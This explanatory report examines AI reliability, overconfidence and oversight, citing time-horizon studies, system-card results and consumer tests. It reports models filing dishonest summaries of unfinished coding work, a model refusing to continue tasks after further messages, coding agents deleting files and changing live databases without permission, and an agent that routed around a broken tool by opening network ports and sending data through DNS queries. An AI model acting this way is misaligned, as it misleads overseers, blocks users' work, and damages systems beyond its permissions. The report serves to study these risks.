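The exact length of the time horizons is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

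METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks have clearer instructions and success criteria than most jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google.

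Models have also become more honest about unfinished work. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a model has to summarise a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. The technology firm Digital Applied (2026) reports from the Claude Fable 5 system card that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

Every session in that test contained unfinished work, so the 4.6% rate doesn't apply to all coding jobs. If an agent left 10 of every 100 jobs unfinished, a user would get six or seven false reports per 100 jobs at Sonnet 4.6's rate and about one per 200 at Fable 5's. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1, a later model, was less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

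A model can improve on one kind of honesty without improving on another. In tests of factual knowledge without web search, Anthropic found that Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, generally gave more right answers than Opus 4.8. It also gave more wrong answers on three of the four tests, because Opus 4.8 abstained more often. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a surprising number of cases where the model confidently stated answers it was unsure of.

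### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each with a probability ε of an error, and the model catches and repairs a share *c* of its errors. If any remaining error ruins the task, the chance of success is

$$P = \bigl(1 - \varepsilon(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

If each step is 99% reliable, ε is 0.01. The table shows how success depends on the number of steps and on how many errors the model catches.

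| Steps | No errors caught | Nine in ten caught | 99 in 100 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

The formula gives some support to the optimistic view. Catching nine errors in ten lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate, so a modest improvement in reliability can greatly extend what it can do.

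A 50% success rate is far from dependable. If the chance of failure were the same for every hour of a task's length, a model that succeeds on half of 27-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 8.7 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. METR fits a different curve, so its estimates would not match these exactly. It does not publish the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, partly because measuring it would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

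The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely. A persistent false belief breaks this assumption. Suppose an agent building a booking system assumes that a database stores local times, but it actually stores Coordinated Universal Time. The agent uses the assumption in every calculation and in the tests it writes, so the tests pass. Checking 50 calculations against the same assumption would not expose the mistake.

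The same number of errors can cause fewer failed tasks if the errors occur together. Imagine 100 tasks of 100 steps each, with errors in 1% of the steps, or 100 errors in total. If the errors are independent, about 37 tasks will contain none. If one false belief causes all 100 errors in a single task, the other 99 tasks will be error-free. But a model that would catch nine in ten independent errors will probably either find the false belief behind these errors or catch none of them.

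In METR's tests, failures depended heavily on the task. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. METR normally runs each task six times, and if every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would fail on only 1.6% of tasks. Trying again therefore helps with some tasks, but for many others the agent needs new information or a different method.

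### The agent that made 847 attempts

Claude Mythos Preview tried to use a broken tool 847 times, an extreme case of failures that depend on each other. If each attempt had independently had a 1% chance of working, the chance of all 847 failing would have been about 0.02%. More attempts of the same kind could not help while the tool stayed broken.

According to a summary of Anthropic's findings posted on monkfrom.earth, a personal blog, the agent tried different methods, including opening network ports and sending information through DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up website addresses. An internal representation of desperation grew stronger as the attempts continued.

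On a company's network, a workaround like these could also bypass a security restriction. An agent could do this without intending to evade its supervisors if it failed to recognise that it should stop and ask for help.

Some agents stop too early instead. Anthropic reports that several people who used Mythos Preview internally saw it give up on a task as too difficult, then refuse to continue even after further messages. The user at least knows that the work is unfinished.

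### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Long tasks contain many simple judgements, and even the best models sometimes get these wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts in groups of four closely related ones. In one prompt, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

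In a comparison that included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic systems, the top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. When they had to answer all four prompts in a group correctly, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. They answered at least one prompt correctly in every group.

Independent errors would account for much of this fall. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four prompts in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower score is therefore weak evidence that the model is especially inconsistent between related prompts. It still matters in practice, because a company that needs four such judgements for every invoice would have to correct about one invoice in seven.

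The researchers chose prompts where a failure would look absurd, and each group began with a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. The failure rates therefore don't represent easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. If a model misreads a picture at the start, a longer chain of thought may build on the mistake.

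### Rarer errors with less review

The number of errors that get past human review depends on how much work the model does, how often it makes mistakes and what share of those mistakes reviewers miss. The total can rise even as the error rate falls if the model does enough additional work or reviewers miss a large enough share of its mistakes.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per day | 1,000 | 20,000 |
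| Error rate per step | 2% | 0.2% |
| Errors per day | 20 | 40 |
| Share of errors that people miss | 20% | 80% |
| Errors missed per day | 4 | 32 |

The newer agent makes a tenth as many errors per step, but it takes 20 times as many steps, and people miss four times as large a share of its errors. The total number of missed errors therefore rises eightfold, even though the number per 1,000 steps falls from 4 to 1.6.

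Which figure matters more depends on the harm. Someone who buys a single piece of work is better off with the newer agent, but the total matters more if a few errors could each permanently destroy data.

Some evidence suggests that better models get less supervision. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's view that greater capability creates "a natural incentive for users to oversee them less closely". Anthropic also says that it often gave Mythos Preview wider access to tools and systems than it gave earlier models, with less frequent human interaction. Less supervision could be a reasonable response to a more reliable model, and becomes a problem only if supervision falls faster than the risk.

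The severity of errors can also differ between models. Anthropic took records of coding sessions in which Claude models had acted destructively without proper permission, for example by deleting files or changing a live database. It cut each record just before the destructive action and let different models continue for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8, and its destructive actions tended to have wider effects, such as changing a shared database instead of local code.

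Anthropic flagged only 1–2% of sessions as destructive, and the test recreated situations where a model had already gone wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 both simulated most of the tools and judged the results. Anthropic describes the behaviour as overeagerness, which is different from overconfidence. The result therefore shows that a more capable model can make more damaging mistakes, but it doesn't show that false confidence caused them.

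Human review is most important for tasks that are hard to check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests in which models designed new AI evaluations and scored philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. A 27-hour time horizon on checkable tasks is therefore a poor guide to how long a model can work unsupervised on tasks that call for judgement.

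### Confident answers to everyday questions

Most people use chatbots for much shorter tasks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Its first report covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers on criteria including factual accuracy, consistency and how well they communicated uncertainty.

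Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule that applied in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. There were also a few clear inconsistencies. Someone who asks a question only once cannot see that the chatbot might answer differently the next day.

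The Open Data Institute (ODI) also found that models were highly inconsistent when answering questions about British public services. In *Can you trust AI?* (Laughlin), a researcher at the consumer group Which? describes asking ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The allowance was actually £20,000. ChatGPT gave confident advice without correcting the figure, and following that advice could have broken the tax rules.

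About half of UK adults used AI to search for information, and nearly half of these users trusted it to a great or reasonable extent, according to a Which? survey reported by TechRound. Among frequent users, 65% did. Good experiences may have increased frequent users' trust, or people who already trusted AI may have used it more. The survey cannot show which, or whether people trusted right answers more than wrong ones.

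Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report on why people follow bad advice from automated systems. People may miss signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. A fluent, confident answer could make both more likely.

### Invented court citations

Court cases provide some of the clearest evidence of harm. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of these cases was real, and it answered yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

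The lawyer was asking ChatGPT to check its own answer without outside information. Looking up the case in a legal database would have exposed the problem within minutes, but ChatGPT's confident reply made that check seem unnecessary.

Courts have continued to find invented citations since then. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of these cases, and it had grown to hundreds by late 2025. The total doesn't measure how often AI invents citations, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. The total could also grow because more people use AI or judges check more carefully, even if newer models make fewer mistakes.

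### How expressed confidence affects trust

Experiments show that a model's wording can change how much people rely on it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

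Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence helped people judge which answers to trust.

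Hedging helps only if it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 90% of confident answers but only 60% of hedged ones. If the model never hedges, the user accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones.

| Answers with a hedge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 18 |
| 20 chosen at random | 67.2 | 16.8 |
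| 15 wrong and 5 right | 70.5 | 13.5 |

When a model hedges at random, users reject four more right answers for every wrong one they avoid accepting. With well-placed hedging, they reject one right answer for every three wrong ones they avoid. Training a model only to sound less certain could therefore leave users worse off, while calibration that separates right answers from wrong ones would help them.

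### When the failures would weaken oversight

A supervisor cannot read everything that a large group of agents produces, and may use the agents' stated confidence to decide what to check. Suppose ten of 200 reports contain serious errors, and the supervisor has time to check only the 20 with the lowest stated confidence. If confidence is a good guide to errors, those 20 might include eight of the faulty reports. If confidence has no relation to errors, the 20 will include one faulty report on average. If the agents are most confident about the faulty reports, the 20 will include none.

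A random sample of 20 would also contain one faulty report on average, however confident the agents were. Checking some reports at random therefore protects the supervisor against misleading confidence, though these checks don't take advantage of confidence when it is reliable.

These failures would seriously weaken oversight only if the reports were misleading where the work is wrong and people relied on them anyway. Other checks would also have to miss the errors, perhaps because the reviewing model shares the first model's false belief. The damage would also have to be impossible to reverse by the time anyone noticed it. A supervisor can correct a wrong figure in a draft but may be unable to restore a deleted database.

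This argument holds even if the model has no hidden aims and does not resist control, because an honest but mistaken report can mislead a supervisor as much as a deliberate lie. The remedy may differ, since a mistaken model should accept a correction once someone supplies the right evidence, while a model with hidden aims might try to conceal the problem again.

Lawyers have misled courts and paid fines after relying on wrong answers from language models, and coding agents given too much freedom have deleted files and altered live databases without proper permission. Tests by Full Fact and Which? show that people can receive wrong or risky advice, but the tests did not measure whether the advice harmed them. This evidence does not show that overconfidence has already caused a general loss of human control.

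Researchers could test directly whether oversight weakens by planting serious errors in agents' work, giving that work to reviewers, and varying both the agents' past success and the confidence of their reports. If reviewers missed more errors after a long run of good work, or when the reports sounded more certain, the evidence that oversight weakens would be much stronger. The experiment should also count the errors in the agents' normal work, because reviewers who miss a larger share of errors may still let fewer through if the agents make far fewer.
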